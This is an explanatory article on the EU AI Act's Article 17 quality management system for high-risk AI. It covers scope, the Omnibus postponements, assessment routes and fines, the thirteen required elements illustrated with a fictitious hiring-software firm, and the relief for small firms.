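# Article 17 of the EU AI Act: the quality management system for high-risk AI

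## What is the Article 17 duty, whom does it bind and who checks it?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, roughly the companies and public bodies that make them, to run a quality management system (QMS), the set of documented policies, procedures and responsibilities by which a provider keeps its systems in line with the Act. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules on high-risk systems, including Article 17, do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The first providers must comply from 2 December 2027.

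### A product-safety law for software

The Act takes its structure from the EU's rules on goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under those rules, lawmakers set the results a product must achieve, called "essential requirements", and leave the technical detail to European standards bodies, as Berendt, Danos and colleagues explain in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (2025). Before the product is sold, someone has to check that it meets these requirements, a step called the conformity assessment. After sale, public bodies called market surveillance authorities can inspect the product and order it off the market.

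For AI, the essential requirements are in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. They concern the system itself, including its risk management, the quality of its training data, its technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and a few other matters. Section 3 places duties on the provider, including the QMS. For a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, the essential requirements cover the data it used to train the software, while the QMS covers how the company collects and labels such data, how often it repeats its tests and which manager is responsible for the result. Under the consolidated wording in the European Commission's *Article 17*, the QMS must ensure compliance with the whole Regulation and must exist as written policies, procedures and instructions covering at least thirteen elements.

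The Act regulates the provider's procedures as well as the product because testing a finished system mainly shows how it behaved on the day of the test. The test reveals little about how the provider chose its data, or whether anyone will notice if accuracy falls a year later. AI systems also change after sale. Berendt and colleagues give the example of credit-scoring systems that adapt to shifting market conditions. The Act requires a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification", but it exempts changes to a continuously learning system that the provider determined and documented in advance. Both rules depend on the provider keeping track of its changes, so the first element on the Article 17 list includes a procedure for managing modifications. Following a QMS does not prove that a particular system is safe, because the procedures themselves may be poor, so the Act also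 regulates the product.

Quality management systems are much older than AI law. They spread through industry with the international standard ISO 9001, and EU medical-device law already requires manufacturers to run one.

### Whom the duty binds

The Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI* page reprints the Act's definition of a provider as any person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the system. "Putting into service" includes supply "for own use", according to the definition in Springlex (2024), an online edition of the Act. An employer that builds a CV-screening tool solely for its own personnel department is therefore a provider and needs a QMS.

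The system must also be high-risk, and there are two ways to qualify. One is through its use. Annex III lists eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential public and private services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A system in one of these areas can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, under conditions in Article 6(3). Its provider must then document that assessment and register the system.

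An AI system can also be high-risk through product law. *CHAPTER III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's online copy of the relevant articles, lists two conditions. The AI system must be a product under one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment. Software that reads scans as part of a medical device is a typical case. The Omnibus narrowed this class a little. AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

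Article 17 applies directly for products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Only a few of the Act's articles apply for products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, and Article 17 is not one of them. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the maker of an AI safety component for an industrial robot has no direct duty under Article 17. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

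Deployers, the organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, have other duties but do not need a QMS under Article 17. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system is a deployer, but it becomes a provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must still supply documentation, warn of known failure modes and give technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

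Article 17 also doesn't apply to companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, as long as they supply only the model. The Act has a separate chapter for them and separate rules on fines, which the European Commission's *Article 101* sets out. If such a company builds its own hiring tool on its model, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must have a QMS for that tool. If a customer builds the tool, the customer must have the QMS, and the two must agree in writing what information and technical access the model's developer will supply.

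### When it applies, and to which systems

Under the original Act, the duty was to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The amending text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reprints from the Official Journal, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they made the change because technical standards and national authorities were late. The standards bodies had missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

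Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to recital 39 of the Omnibus, this grace period covers the type and model rather than the individual copy, so one unit lawfully on the market before the deadline is enough. A provider that sells its first unit in November 2027 can go on selling identical units for years without a QMS, which gives firms a reason to launch early. The exception is for systems intended for use by public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

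How much this matters in practice depends on what counts as a significant change, and the Omnibus gives no test for that. The article refers to "significant changes", but the recital also says the grace period applies only if the design is unchanged. Software that is updated every month may or may not keep the grace period.

### The two assessment routes

Annex VI of the Act describes "internal control", which the provider carries out alone, so no outsider has to see the QMS before the system goes on sale. The provider first verifies that its QMS complies with Article 17. It then examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the essential requirements. Lastly, it checks that the design and development process, and the plan for monitoring the system after sale, are consistent with that documentation. If the provider is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity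 and affixes the CE mark.

Annex VII brings in a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. The steps in the European Commission's *Annex VII* are as follows:

1. The provider applies to one notified body. It submits the documentation of its QMS, a list of all the AI systems that the QMS covers, and the technical documentation for each.
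2. The notified body decides whether the QMS satisfies Article 17 and gives the provider a reasoned decision.
3. On a separate application, the notified body examines the technical documentation of the individual system. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. It may ask for more tests and must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort it can demand access to the trained model, including its parameters.
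4. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. If the training data fall short, the provider must retrain the system before it applies again.
5. The provider reports any intended change to the QMS, or to the list of systems under it. The notified body decides whether its approval still holds or whether it must reassess.
6. The notified body carries out periodic audits, with access to the premises where the provider designs and tests its systems. It may test certified systems again. The annex sets no interval between audits.

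Article 43 determines which route a provider takes. The table combines the European Commission's *Article 43* with the Omnibus's new third paragraph.

| Type of system | Assessment before sale | Does an outsider assess the QMS? |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics) | Annex VI or VII, at the provider's choice, if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's own common specifications; otherwise Annex VII | Only under Annex VII |
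| Annex III, points 2 to 8 (all other listed uses) | Annex VI | No |
| Annex I, Section A (e.g. medical devices) | The procedure in the product's own law, extended to the essential requirements and the QMS | Yes, where that procedure involves a notified body |

Providers of biometric systems do not yet have this choice in practice, because it depends on harmonised standards that cover the essential requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. By October 2026 only one was available under the Act, and it concerns the QMS. Unless more standards or common specifications become available before December 2027, providers will need a notified body. The market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place if police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions are to use the system.

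For Annex I products, the original Article 43(3) brought the essential requirements into the product's existing assessment but left out the QMS. The Omnibus added an assessment of the QMS, along with Annex VII's rules on approval, notice of changes and periodic audits. Its recitals call this a technical correction. A manufacturer whose product law lets it avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards may still do so, provided it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the essential requirements. The amended paragraph does not specify who assesses the QMS in that case.

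With some exceptions, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, is the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI systems built into very large online platforms. When such a system needs a third-party assessment, the Office is responsible for the assessment and the Commission entrusts the work to notified bodies.

### Should providers check themselves?

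Seven of the eight Annex III areas fall under internal control, and critics have objected to this since the first draft. In *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), the EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, asked for third parties to assess every high-risk system before sale. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) accepted a role for internal checks but called for stronger institutional safeguards around them and verifiable criteria in place of vague concepts.

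Berendt and colleagues make the fullest case, pointing out that the self-assessed areas are particularly sensitive for fundamental rights. They cite a welfare-fraud system in Rotterdam that disproportionately targeted people on low incomes, and hiring software from the American company Workday, which faces a discrimination lawsuit. They argue that in both cases outsiders raised the alarm after internal evaluations had failed to detect or disclose the harm. The Workday example is weaker than they suggest, because the court had only let an age-discrimination claim proceed on a collective basis and had not found bias. Neither system was checked under Article 17, so the cases cannot show how well Annex VI will work. They do illustrate the underlying problem that a provider has little incentive to look hard for faults that would delay its own product. Two of the paper's nine authors work for TÜV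 Informationstechnik, a testing and certification company that could gain business from compulsory audits.

The European Commission proposed self-assessment in 2021. *Recital 125* justifies it on the grounds that professional certifiers have experience in product safety and that the risks in the other areas are different in nature. An inspector who knows how to test a lift has no obvious way to test whether an exam-grading system is fair. The recital calls the limit on outside assessment suitable "at least in an initial phase", and Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend all or part of Annex VII to the other seven areas without a new law. Before doing so, the Commission must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

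The capacity argument looks fairly strong for now. The 2026 postponement happened partly because member states were late in setting up their conformity assessment frameworks, and compulsory audits in seven more areas would have added to the queue. The argument will weaken as notified bodies gain staff and experience. Berendt and colleagues want the German government to press for extending compulsory audits under Article 43(6). The Omnibus did not change the division between the two routes.

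### Fines

Most providers assess themselves, so much of the pressure to comply comes from the fines they risk if an authority later finds a breach. Article 16 lists the QMS among a provider's obligations, and Article 99 sets the fine for breaching them. In the consolidated text of the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion risks a fine of up to €60 million. Giving incorrect or misleading information to an authority or a notified body carries a separate maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

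For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), the cap is the lower of the two figures. An SME with a turnover of €10 million faces at most €300,000 (3% of turnover) for a breach of Article 17, not €15 million. The Omnibus extended this lower cap to small mid-cap enterprises, the next size class up. When setting the actual fine, authorities must weigh the gravity and duration of the breach, whether it was intentional, and how far the firm cooperated. For systems under its own supervision, the AI Office can also impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a provider fails to comply with the Office's decisions.

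## What must the quality management system contain?

Article 17(1) lists thirteen elements, lettered (a) to (m), that every QMS must contain. The list is general. For instance, it requires test procedures but no particular test or result. EN 18286, the European standard for this QMS, supplies much of the missing detail, and providers may follow it or comply another way. The clauses discussed below come from *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released for public comment in October 2025.

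The published standard differs from that draft, but CEN-CENELEC's publication announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), does not list the changes. Webinar slides from the British standards body BSI (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, *EN 18286*, 2026) give two clues. They refer to a note in the final draft saying that "provider" means the provider of a high-risk system. They also cite clauses that the October draft did not have, such as 8.9 and 9.7, so some clause numbers in the published version are likely to differ.

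"Quality" in the draft means meeting the legal requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Under ISO 9001 it also includes meeting customers' expectations. Standards specialist adamleonsmith writes in the post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that this surprises many people who are new to regulatory quality systems. By the draft's definition, hiring software that unlawfully marks down older applicants would be poor quality even if employers loved it. In the draft, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility.

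A firm of 40 people in Ireland sells employers in Ireland, Germany and France software that ranks job applicants. Employers upload CVs, and the software, which runs on a language model rented from a large developer, returns a ranked list. The firm and its figures are fictitious. The table shows what each element might produce at this firm, with the clauses that the draft's correspondence table assigns to that element.

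| Point | Subject | Draft clauses | What the firm produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Compliance strategy, including changes to the system | 4.4, 9.3 | Strategy paper; rule on when retraining is a substantial modification |
| (b) | Design and design verification | 8.3 | List of testable requirements |
| (c) | Development and quality control | 8.4 | Release checklist |
| (d) | Tests and their frequency | 8.4 | Test plan with pass marks |
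| (e) | Technical specifications | 4.4 | Table matching each essential requirement to a standard or method |
| (f) | Data management | 8.5 | Record of each dataset's origin, labelling and deletion date |
| (g) | Risk management | 8.1 | Risk register with a named approver |
| (h) | Post-market monitoring | 9.4 | Monitoring plan with alarm thresholds |
| (i) | Serious incidents | 9.5 | Reporting procedure with deadlines |
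| (j) | Communication | 7.3 | Contact list and message templates |
| (k) | Record-keeping | 4.5, 8.7 | QMS manual; technical file for each product |
| (l) | Resources and security of supply | 7.1, 9.2 | Staffing plan; supplier file |
| (m) | Accountability | 5.3 | Table of responsibilities |

### Compliance strategy and technical specifications (a, e)

Point (a) requires a strategy for complying with the Act, including its conformity assessment procedures. Under clause 4.4, the strategy must be in writing and cover the QMS itself, the essential requirements, post-market monitoring, serious incidents and data. The firm's paper starts by classifying the product under employment in Annex III, so the firm will carry out the conformity assessment itself. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), expects the strategy to state at least which procedure applies. Its non-binding guide to Article 17, last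 revised in December 2025, explains how it interprets each of the thirteen elements.

Point (e) covers how the provider will show that the product meets the essential requirements. Under clause 4.4, the provider can use one or more of four means: harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal, common specifications adopted by the Commission, other standards, and other technical solutions, including ones developed in-house. A provider that uses either of the last two must record which requirements the harmonised standards and common specifications do not cover, justify its own measures and supply objective evidence that they work.

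The companion standards on risk, data, bias, accuracy and cybersecurity are not yet listed in the Official Journal, so nearly every row in the firm's table needs its own argument for now. For human oversight, the firm might write that recruiters see the reasons behind each ranking and can reorder the list. It could also attach the results of a trial in which recruiters had to spot rankings that the firm had deliberately corrupted.

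Point (a) also covers changes to the system. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. AESIA distinguishes substantial, non-substantial and predefined changes and wants every change to pass the same kinds of quality control as the original system. The firm retrains its model every three months, so it needs a rule along these lines:

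- Retraining on the same kinds of data for the same kinds of jobs is a pre-determined change, if the new version passes the full test plan.
- Correcting a display fault is a non-substantial change. The firm tests it and logs it.
- Adding video interviews, or offering the software for promotion decisions, is a substantial modification. The firm carries out a new assessment before release.

Clause 9.3 suggests that the firm should document in advance the expected effect of retraining on performance, a way to tell versions apart, the update steps, the test data and numerical limits, and the risks, including the cumulative effect of successive changes. Eight retrainings may each seem harmless compared with the previous version but together move the model far from the one the firm assessed, so the firm should also compare each version with the original.

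### Design, development and testing (b, c, d)

Clause 8.3 requires the provider to translate the law into product requirements that engineers can build to and check. These must be complete, unambiguous and consistent with each other, and the provider must review and approve them before the product goes on sale. For example, the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, but an engineer cannot test for it until the provider decides what accuracy means for a ranked list of applicants.

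Under clause 8.4, test plans must contain "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. The tests must be reproducible and must also cover foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter who rejects everyone below a certain rank without opening the CVs. Before training starts, the firm might fix these pass marks:

- Where a panel of recruiters agrees which of two applicants is stronger, the software ranks that person higher in at least 85% of pairs.
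- Women's share of the top tenth of the ranking is within three percentage points of their share of the qualified applicants.
- Changing the layout of a CV, but not its content, moves the applicant by no more than two places in a hundred.

Neither the Act nor the draft sets figures like these. Writing them down first keeps the firm from relaxing them after seeing the results, but the firm could still choose lenient figures from the start. The main check on that is an auditor or authority who later reads the plan and asks why the firm chose 85%.

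The draft separates verification, which confirms that the system meets its specifications, from validation, which confirms that the specifications suit the intended purpose. A model trained to predict whom employers hired in the past could pass verification but would fail validation if those employers had routinely overlooked good candidates, because the software is supposed to find suitable people. The provider must finish validation before sale, and again before releasing any modification, even a non-substantial one. Article 17 also requires the provider to set how often it tests. The firm tests before every release and every three months in between.

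According to AESIA's guide, a test record should include the versions of the data and the model, the expected and actual results, whether the system passed, and how critical any failure is. If the test follows a correction, the record should also identify the earlier failed test and describe the fix. The guide recommends that providers of any size keep testers separate from designers and developers. With 40 staff, the firm could ask an engineer who works on another product to run the tests.

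People outside the firm may also have a part in testing. The draft says providers "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, and gives the example of systems that recruit or manage workers, like the firm's, for which "it is essential to consult workers and workers' representatives". An annex recommends starting before design work begins and paying particular attention to disadvantaged groups. The firm might ask a trade union and a disability organisation which kinds of career history its software is likely to misread. Because the draft says only "should consider", skipping the consultation wouldn't breach it, but the firm would have trouble explaining to an authority why it had ignored an example that covers its own product.

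### Data (f)

Point (f) requires systems and procedures for everything a provider does with data before the product goes on sale, from acquisition and labelling to storage, filtering and retention. Clause 8.5 repeats the list almost word for word and adds processes for planning and preparing data, and a mechanism for destroying or archiving data when the system is retired. The draft refers providers to two other standards for judging whether the data are good enough: prEN 18284 on dataset quality and prEN 18283 on bias.

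AESIA is more concrete, and wants the QMS to specify who is responsible for each data process, which tools they use, what evidence they keep and what criteria they use to review it. It also summarises the Act's rules for the datasets themselves, including that they be relevant and representative, suit the place and setting where the system is used, and be analysed for bias.

For each batch of CVs, the firm's data record shows which employer supplied it, what the applicants were told about its use, which records the firm filtered out and when it will delete the rest. The entry on labelling needs the most care because if "good candidate" just means "the employer hired this person", the firm is training its model to copy old decisions. Its procedure might therefore require two trained assessors to label a sample independently, and the firm to measure how often they agree.

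EU data-protection law limits how long the firm may keep the CVs of rejected applicants, but under the draft, destroying data must not prevent a provider from showing compliance. The firm could keep test results and statistical summaries after deleting the CVs, but it must decide what to keep before the first deletion date, because it cannot rerun a test on deleted data.

### Risk, monitoring and incidents (g, h, i)

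Point (g) makes the risk management system required by Article 9 part of the QMS. The draft adds little to this, since clause 8.1 requires such a system but refers to prEN 18228, another standard in preparation, for the method. The draft's correspondence table lists point (g) as covered only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9.

Clause 5.3 is more demanding because it requires the provider to assign the approval of risk controls to a specific role. Suppose the firm finds that its software marks down people with career breaks, which mostly affects mothers and carers. An engineer proposes removing employment gaps from the model's inputs. The firm has its chief operating officer decide whether that is enough, because the head of product is also responsible for release dates. The clause does not require this independence, but without it the person under the most pressure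 to release the software would decide whether it is safe.

How to measure such a risk is less clear. AESIA describes risk as probability multiplied by impact. The draft describes it as a combination of probability and severity, and says severity need not be a number. For fundamental rights, severity depends on how many people the harm affects, whether anyone can undo it, and whether it falls on children or others at particular risk. The draft's approach suits the firm better, because the chief operating officer would learn more from a description of who loses interviews and how often than from a precise-looking score of 12 out of 25 for sex discrimination.

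Point (h) requires post-market monitoring, which under clause 9.4 lasts from the first sale until nobody uses the system. The provider must actively collect information from customers, logs, complaints and authorities, and track whether its risk controls work. Its procedures must define, as applicable, what counts as a breach, such as a single event, a run of events or a gradual drift past a threshold. The firm might plan to compare women's share of the top tenth with their share of qualified applicants every month, for each employer, and to open an investigation if the gap exceeds three percentage points two months in a row.

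The firm can't do this alone, because the software runs inside its customers' recruitment systems. In such cases, the draft requires the provider to put monitoring requirements in the instructions for use if they are necessary to mitigate risk. The firm therefore asks employers to send monthly totals. Rejected applicants are harder to reach, because they have no contract with the firm and may not know it exists. Under clause 8.7, the instructions must describe, where applicable, how people affected by the system can contribute to monitoring. The firm could give employers a complaints link to include in rejection letters.

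Point (i) requires procedures for reporting serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. If the exact place is unknown, the provider should use the deployer's business location, according to the law firm Freshfields' account of the Commission's draft guidance. The table compares the deadlines in the European Commission's *Article 73* with those in clause 9.5 of the October draft.

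| Trigger | Latest report under the Act | Latest report under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | Not mentioned |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

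The gap in the first row matters for hiring software. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a widespread infringement. That definition covers a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where it originated or took place. If the Irish firm releases an update that marks down applicants over 50 in Germany and France, it may have two days to report, but a procedure copied from the draft standard would give it fifteen. The law firm CMS repeats the mistake in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, which describes the draft's periods as "statutory timelines" and also leaves out widespread infringement.

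Clause 9.5 of the draft also gives no starting point for the reporting periods. Under Article 73, the maximum period runs from the moment the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The clause lists the periods straight after a sentence about reporting once the provider has established a causal link or a plausible one, so a reader could conclude that the period starts only after an investigation. The firm should take both the triggers and the starting point from the Act rather than the standard. If it doesn't yet know enough, it can send an incomplete report first and the full one later.

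After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before it informs the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Engineers who discover a discriminatory update will want to change the model at once, so the firm's procedure begins with saving a copy of the model and its logs. AESIA also expects the QMS to name who notifies the authorities and who resolves the incident, and to set out how the firm will instruct all its customers if the fault affects several of them.

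### Communication, records, resources and accountability (j to m)

Point (j) covers communication with authorities, notified bodies, customers and other interested parties. Under clause 7.3, the provider must tell the relevant parties when a product breaches the requirements and how it is responding. It must also be able to answer an authority's reasoned request in time, with logs if necessary. AESIA wants a defined channel, format and responsible person for each kind of message, as well as tools for giving access to data, records and source code. The provider needs a monitored mailbox, someone to cover for the responsible person during holidays, and a tested way of exporting its logs.

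Point (k), record-keeping, involves two sets of documents. The QMS documentation describes how the firm works and, under clause 4.5, must be common to all the AI systems the QMS covers. The provider writes it for auditors, in an official EU language, and controls its versions. The technical documentation under clause 8.7 describes one product in detail. The rule that every release must pass a fairness test belongs in the QMS manual, while the result for version 3.2 of the ranking software belongs in that product's technical file. If the firm launches a second high-risk product, it can keep the manual after checking whether its processes still fit, but it must start a new technical file. Naderi and colleagues make the same distinction between common documentation and evidence for each system.

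A well-kept manual is weak evidence that staff follow it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which turns the Act's requirements into checks, draws three QMS checks from ISO 9001: whether top management has issued a quality policy, whether the provider controls its documents across the life cycle, and whether it audits itself periodically. The October draft has no separate clause on internal audits and mentions only that a management review "should" consider their results. The firm would do well to add an audit anyway, for instance by tracing one release a year from requirement to test result.

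Point (l) requires resource management, including measures for security of supply. Clause 7.1 lists staff, knowledge, infrastructure and time. Clause 9.2 deals with suppliers of components, data and services: the provider must set criteria for choosing them, monitor their performance and control what they supply through its own QMS. That will be hard for a firm of 40 people that rents a language model from one of the world's largest companies. The firm cannot inspect the developer's offices or dictate its release schedule, but it can insist on a fixed model version, run its full test plan before accepting a new one and keep a tested model from a second supplier in reserve. AESIA offers little help with suppliers. Its chapter on resources follows ISO 9001 in covering details such as workplace lighting and noise, but gives no advice on security of supply.

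Point (m) requires an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff for every other element. In its model table, AESIA assigns the compliance strategy to a lawyer, testing and monitoring to the quality assurance team, incidents to a quality manager, and contact with authorities to the data protection officer or legal department. A firm of 40 may not have all these people, and AESIA accepts in its guide that one AI system manager may be in charge of both data and risk in a small company. Under clause 5.3 the firm may also outsource tasks, for example by hiring a consultant to run its monitoring, but it remains responsible for the consultant's work.

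## How far may small or already regulated firms scale it down?

A 40-person firm that sells hiring software needs the same thirteen QMS elements as a company of 4,000. Article 17(2) lets the smaller firm implement them more simply, and Article 63 lets some firms simplify further. Separate rules apply to financial institutions and to companies that already run a quality system under another EU law, such as makers of medical devices.

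### What can shrink

Article 17(2) requires providers to implement the elements in proportion to the size of their organisation. In the European Commission's consolidated text, it adds that they must "in any event" respect the degree of rigour and level of protection their systems need to comply with the Act. Size therefore affects only how a provider carries out an element. The table gives invented examples for two providers of hiring software.

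| Element | Provider with 4,000 staff | Provider with 40 staff | Same for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance strategy (a) | Long paper from the legal department | Five pages | Covers the assessment route and changes to the system |
| Testing (d) | Separate test team | Engineer from another product | Every release passes the full test plan |
| Incidents (i) | On-call team | Two people who cover for each other | The Act's reporting deadlines |
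| Records (k) | Document-management software | Shared folder with version control | Authorities can see the documents for ten years after the system goes on sale |
| Accountability (m) | Committee and job descriptions | One page of names, with several tasks per person | Someone answers for every element |

CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft of EN 18286 accommodates small organisations. It allows a provider to be a sole trader, who then counts as the whole of "top management". It also lets a firm include its quality policy in a wider policy document, keep records in any format, and get the expertise it lacks from outside.

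A small firm must provide the same level of protection as a large one. If hiring software wrongly marks an applicant down for a career break, the applicant loses the interview whether the vendor employs 40 people or 4,000. If the vendor's fairness test needs 5,000 CVs to detect such an error reliably, a small budget doesn't justify using only 500.

Where the draft scales its own requirements, it does so mostly by risk rather than size. Data management must be "appropriate and proportionate to the risk of the AI system", and a provider's criteria for choosing suppliers must also be proportionate to risk. Periodic reviews of the QMS should reflect the risks, as long as the provider maintains the rigour and the level of protection. A three-person firm whose software ranks a million applicants a year would get little relief from these clauses.

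The draft also gives small firms no legal protection if they leave things out. Its Annex ZA, the table that links clauses to provisions of the Act, marks Article 17(2) "Not covered", the only entry with that remark. A provider that follows the relevant clauses in full can expect a presumption of conformity for the elements they cover, now that the Official Journal cites the standard. If it shortens a procedure because it is small, it has to justify that itself to an auditor or authority. The published standard may have a different entry for Article 17(2), so a firm should check it before relying on this one.

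### What the Omnibus changed

The original Article 17(2) already required all providers to implement the quality management system in proportion to their size. The Omnibus added a specific mention of SMEs, including start-ups, and of small mid-caps. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal described this as extending an existing privilege for SMEs to small mid-caps, but the original sentence didn't mention SMEs. A company of 600 people can now cite wording that names its size class, though it could have made much the same argument before.

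The change to Article 63 matters more. The original wording, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 63* page, let microenterprises comply with "certain elements" of the QMS in a simplified way. The Omnibus extended this option to all SMEs. Two Commission recommendations define the size classes, 2003/361/EC for SMEs and 2025/1099 for small mid-caps. To qualify for a class, a firm must meet the staff limit and at least one of the two financial limits.

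| Class | Staff | Annual turnover | Balance-sheet total | Article 63 route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Fewer than 10 | Up to €2 million | Up to €2 million | Yes, since the original Act |
| Small | Fewer than 50 | Up to €10 million | Up to €10 million | Yes, since the Omnibus |
| Medium | Fewer than 250 | Up to €50 million | Up to €43 million | Yes, since the Omnibus |
| Small mid-cap | Fewer than 750 | Up to €150 million | Up to €129 million | No |

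The route is open only to SMEs without "partner" or "linked" enterprises. Broadly, two enterprises are partners if one holds at least 25% of the other, and linked if one controls the other. Venture capital funds and some other investors can hold up to half of a firm without becoming partners, so many start-ups will still qualify.

The condition stops a large group from using a small subsidiary to get the relief, but it also excludes firms whose whole group is small. If the 40-person hiring firm sets up a wholly owned sales company in Germany with three employees, it has a linked enterprise and loses the relief, even though the two together are still a small enterprise.

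Firms that qualify don't yet know which elements they may simplify, because Article 63 leaves that to European Commission guidelines and sets no deadline for them. In November 2025, the Commission listed the guidelines among its work in preparation. In October 2026, its *Article 63* (2026) page still listed them as to be developed. The 2025 list referred to simplification for "SMEs and SMCs", but the adopted article doesn't let small mid-caps (SMCs) use this route.

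Whatever the guidelines contain, Article 63(2) requires firms on this route to meet the essential requirements in full, along with the duties on post-market monitoring and serious incidents. A shorter written procedure for handling complaints may be acceptable, but the firm must still monitor its product. Until the guidelines appear, a cautious SME would keep all thirteen elements and scale their form under Article 17(2).

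A separate simplification covers the technical file for each product. The amended Article 11, as reprinted by the Future of Life Institute, lets SMEs and small mid-caps use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. A firm within the size limits still qualifies if it has a partner or linked enterprise.

### What it costs, and whether size should matter

Lawmakers created the Article 63 route because of the cost of a QMS. Recital 146 of the Act, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 146* page, describes the QMS as "one of the most costly obligations".

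The main cost estimate comes from a 2021 study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, led for the Commission's impact assessment. It forecast that a company without a QMS would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up and €71,400 a year maintaining it. The study predates the final Act and EN 18286, so its forecast could not draw on any company's experience of building an Article 17 system.

At the turnover limits in the table above, the set-up cost would be about 10% to 17% of annual turnover for a microenterprise, 2% to 3% for a small firm and 0.1% to 0.2% for a small mid-cap. These percentages probably overstate the difference, because a firm of eight people can write shorter procedures than a firm of 700. But some of the work, such as reading the law and designing a valid fairness test, takes about as long at either firm.

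The European Commission projected that the Omnibus would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. That range covers the whole proposal, of which the QMS relief was a small part. It also includes savings from changes that lawmakers later rejected or weakened. For example, the Commission wanted to abolish the registration duty for systems that are exempt from the high-risk class, but the final law only simplifies it. The Commission did no impact assessment for the proposal, arguing that the amendments were technical and left no meaningful options to compare. Its consultation of small firms on the wider digital package drew 106 written responses.

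Business associations mostly based their arguments on growth. The German AI association KIBV (2026) pointed to companies that have just outgrown the SME definition but face the same difficulties with compliance and raising capital. According to ACT (2026), which represents app developers, a sudden move to the full obligations can discourage firms from expanding within the EU. The lawmakers accepted this reasoning, and in the recitals the European Union describes small mid-caps as faster-growing and more innovative than SMEs, with similar administrative burdens.

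SMEunited, which represents small businesses, put more weight on timing. Its president said SMEs need "clear rules and adapted tools" before they start work on compliance (EUbusiness, *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness*, 2025). By that standard, the Article 63 route isn't ready yet.

The objection to scaling the system down for small providers is that a provider's size is a poor guide to the harm its product can do. A small toy factory has limited output, but a small software firm can sell a hiring tool to hundreds of employers and affect more applicants than a large company that built one for its own use. Small providers may also be more vulnerable to losing staff. If the only engineer who knows how the model was trained leaves, a firm of ten has a bigger problem than a firm of a thousand, so it needs written records more.

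On its *Digital Omnibus* page, the EESC, an EU advisory body of employers, trade unions and other groups, supports simpler rules for SMEs and small mid-caps. It also suggests lighter treatment for some AI that companies use only internally, on the grounds that the Act's safeguards mostly address risks from public and consumer-facing services. That reasoning fits a tool for sorting invoices, but it applies poorly to hiring or promotion software, which can leave people without jobs even if no consumer ever uses it.

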